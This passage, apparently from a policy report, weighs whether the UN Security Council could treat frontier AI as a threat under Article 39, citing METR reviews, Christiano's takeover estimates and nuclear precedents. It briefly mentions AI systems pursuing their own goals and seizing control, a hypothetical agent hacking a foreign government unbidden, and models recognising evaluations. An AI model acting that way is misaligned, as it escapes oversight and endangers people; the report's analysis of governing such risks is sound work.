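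METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

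A low estimate that rests on a model's limited capabilities is therefore weak evidence about the next model, since developers are trying to make their models more capable. In the nerve gas example, an inspector might report that a factory is harmless because it has no reaction vessels yet, but that report would no longer be reassuring once the vessels arrived.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI from human feedback, spoke about these later systems in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks" within six to twelve months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells,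 2026) gives the full definition.

Christiano was more precise a few days later in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He said the risk of a takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also reported these figures. In the interview, he also put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at about one in three, if nobody slows down.

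*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, he wrote of a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He probably knows more about unreleased systems than most outsiders do, but he gave the interview as a private citizen. For the Council, his view would be expert opinion that is not based on an inspection.

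METR and Christiano could both be right. METR was judging one company's models as they stood in July, while Christiano was predicting what several companies might build by 2029. If both are right, existing systems are not yet very dangerous and the greater danger comes from systems that have not been built, which is a difficult case for Article 39.

Timing alone would not rule out a finding based on Christiano's warning. Three years is well within the "short or medium term" that many commentators use, although their test concerns armed conflict and Christiano was describing something else. Likelihood is a bigger problem, because a one-year risk of 10 per cent is far below the "more likely than not" standard that James Fry suggests for sanctions. That risk would still be enough for anyone who multiplies likelihood by harm, since the harm could extend to most of humanity.

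Careful people can disagree widely about the risk from a future AI system because differences in their estimates for each step multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that one expert is 95 per cent sure that a developer will finish a new system, sees a 20 per cent chance that the finished system will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance that, if it is, its controls will fail. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.05, or about 1 per cent. A second expert agrees about completion but puts the other two chances at 50 and 20 per cent, which gives 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.20, or about 9.5 per cent. The second estimate is ten times the first, although neither expert's assumptions are outlandish.

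### Three kinds of system

Whether the Council could find a threat now depends heavily on which systems it is considering. The table applies three readings of Article 39: strict (an actual, existing threat), middle (possible armed conflict in the short or medium term) and precautionary.

| Case | What exists today that a finding could attach to | Strict reading | Middle reading | Precautionary reading |
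|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems already in use | The models, records of what they have done, and the people, companies and armies using them | Possible for a particular dangerous use | Possible if that use could set off a conflict | Possible |
| A stronger system now in training | Working data centres, a partly trained model, the developer's plans, and tests of earlier models | Probably not | Arguable, since completion is near but the effects are unknown | Possible with credible evidence of danger |
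| Systems nobody has designed | Research, investment, stated ambitions, and rivalry between companies and states | No | No, unless the rivalry is itself close to causing a conflict | Doubtful, because there is little evidence to weigh |

Kelsen's view does not need a column, because on that view all three cases qualify as soon as the Council votes for the finding.

Existing systems are legally the easiest case. If an army used AI to attack a neighbour's power grid, the Council could treat the attack as a threat to the peace much as it would any other attack. An agent that broke into a foreign government's computers without anyone's orders would be harder to classify, partly because lawyers have not settled whether a threat needs a responsible state or armed group. The Ebola resolution suggests that it may not, but the Council used no coercion in that case. METR's reviews also give the Council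 little ground for calling the July models a catastrophic danger in themselves.

An AI system in training resembles the half-built nerve gas factory, but differs greatly in what is uncertain. The effects of nerve gas are known, so the doubts about the factory concern whether it will be completed and what its builders intend. Developers of a new AI model can be fairly sure of finishing it, but they do not know in advance everything it will be able to do. They can test it during training, because a partly trained model already runs, but the tests may mislead them. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

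The UN panel of 2004 asked for evidence of "specific intent", but a company that loses control of its AI system probably didn't intend any harm. John Lango's categories of reckless and negligent threats fit this case better, as does the dictionary sense of a threat as "an approaching menace". A member could therefore argue that AI in training is a threat without accusing anyone of wanting a war, but would need strong evidence that something dangerous was approaching.

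That evidence is missing for systems nobody has designed. A research paper or a company's promise to build superintelligence is a present fact, but it does not show how the system would work or whether its makers could control it. The Council's 1992 statement is a possible precedent because it covered research on weapons of mass destruction, but by then several countries had built such weapons and the world had seen what they could do. Calling all future AI a threat would also include systems that turned out to be harmless or very useful.

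As with the nerve gas factory, other governments' reactions could supply the missing fact in any of the three cases. A country might, for example, move bombers within range of a rival's data centres because it thought the rival was a few months from a decisive AI system. Guterres told the November debate that AI had set off an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. Diplomats can observe a race today, so it is a better basis for a finding than an AI system that nobody has designed yet, although a race is not yet a threat of war.

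### How far the nuclear comparison goes

When the Council took up Iran's nuclear programme, it could start from a treaty that Iran had joined. No comparable treaty limits what the developer of a frontier AI system may build, so there is usually no breach to report. The General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on military AI affirmed that international law applies to it, but the resolution is not binding and does not limit capabilities. The Council can act without a breach, as it did when it told India and Pakistan to stop testing nuclear weapons. Acting without one is harder, though, because members who disagree about how dangerous a programme is can often still agree that its owner has broken a rule.

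AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. The UN's scientific panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and report once a year to a meeting of governments. In September 2026 it published a brief on the summer's events, so it can give the Council an independent account of public evidence, but it has no inspectors to send into data centres. METR gets inside information only by agreement with the companies it reviews, and the terms of that agreement determine what it may publish.

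Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. The closest equivalent to uranium is computing power, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, and outsiders can partly track both. But computing power is a better measure of a developer's effort than of a system's danger, since two developers with the same chips can produce systems with very different abilities. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that agreements would need new verification technology, "just like we did for nuclear", and that work on both software and hardware was under way.

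The IAEA has a duty to refer cases to the Council, but no AI body does. The United States and China have made a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, but it does not bring a case before the other thirteen Council members. The Secretary-General could raise the danger himself under Article 99. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, but he was giving a political warning and did not refer the matter to the Council.

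The veto is probably the largest difference between AI and the cases of South Africa, North Korea and Iran. None of those countries had a veto, although China could protect North Korea for a time. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which can each block any finding about their own companies, as well as a general finding that might later be used against them. The Council could more easily find a threat in a small country's copy of an AI model than in the company that trained the original, even if the original was more capable and its next version would be more dangerous.

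The nuclear cases are also a poor guide to how quickly the Council would need to act. If Christiano's three-year estimate is roughly right, a Council that moved as slowly as it did on North Korea would finish about a decade too late.

### What the legal debate has not settled

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in 2026, says that AI's implications for determining threats under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". It lists this as one of five gaps between the Security Council's awareness of AI and its ability to act on it, along with the lack of a regular source of technical advice. The Center argues that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can attribute to them, whereas AI often involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe.

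The criticism is fair, and it applies even more to systems that do not exist. The Center is mainly concerned with uses of AI in present conflicts, such as automated targeting, disinformation and sanctions evasion. Lawyers could bring most of these uses under Article 39 by looking at the conflict itself, but they could not do that for a system still in training.

Earlier writing on Article 39 can support either side. Coffey requires an actual and existing threat, which would exclude future AI almost entirely. Annan's "latent threat" could include it, but only if the danger were real, which people dispute. Karimi's reasoning about nuclear programmes implies that an unfinished AI system would not entitle one state to bomb another, but it does not settle what the Council may do.

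The Center doubts that the permanent members would agree to a new body or agenda item for AI. It recommends using the Council's existing tools, including regular briefings and the expert groups that monitor sanctions, and wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It also thinks that repeated debates help to form international law, because governments that keep endorsing an idea such as "meaningful human control" find it harder to abandon. Repeated debates may well work for rules on weapons, but they are a slow way to change the meaning of Article 39, especially while the United States uses the same meetings to reject global governance of AI.

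The Council could act more quickly by starting from something it already calls a threat. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported beforehand that the Council's September 2026 debate on terrorism was expected to cover militants' use of AI, and that members were due to adopt a statement with new wording on technology. The Council could rely on its general findings about terrorism and biological weapons to require every state to stop AI developers from helping terrorists make a pathogen, much as it relied on South Africa's existing arms in resolution 418 to forbid help with an unfinished bomb. Such a rule could cover future models as well as present ones without anyone having to decide whether an unbuilt system was itself a threat. It would not cover the danger that worries Christiano most, a system that its own developers cannot stop.
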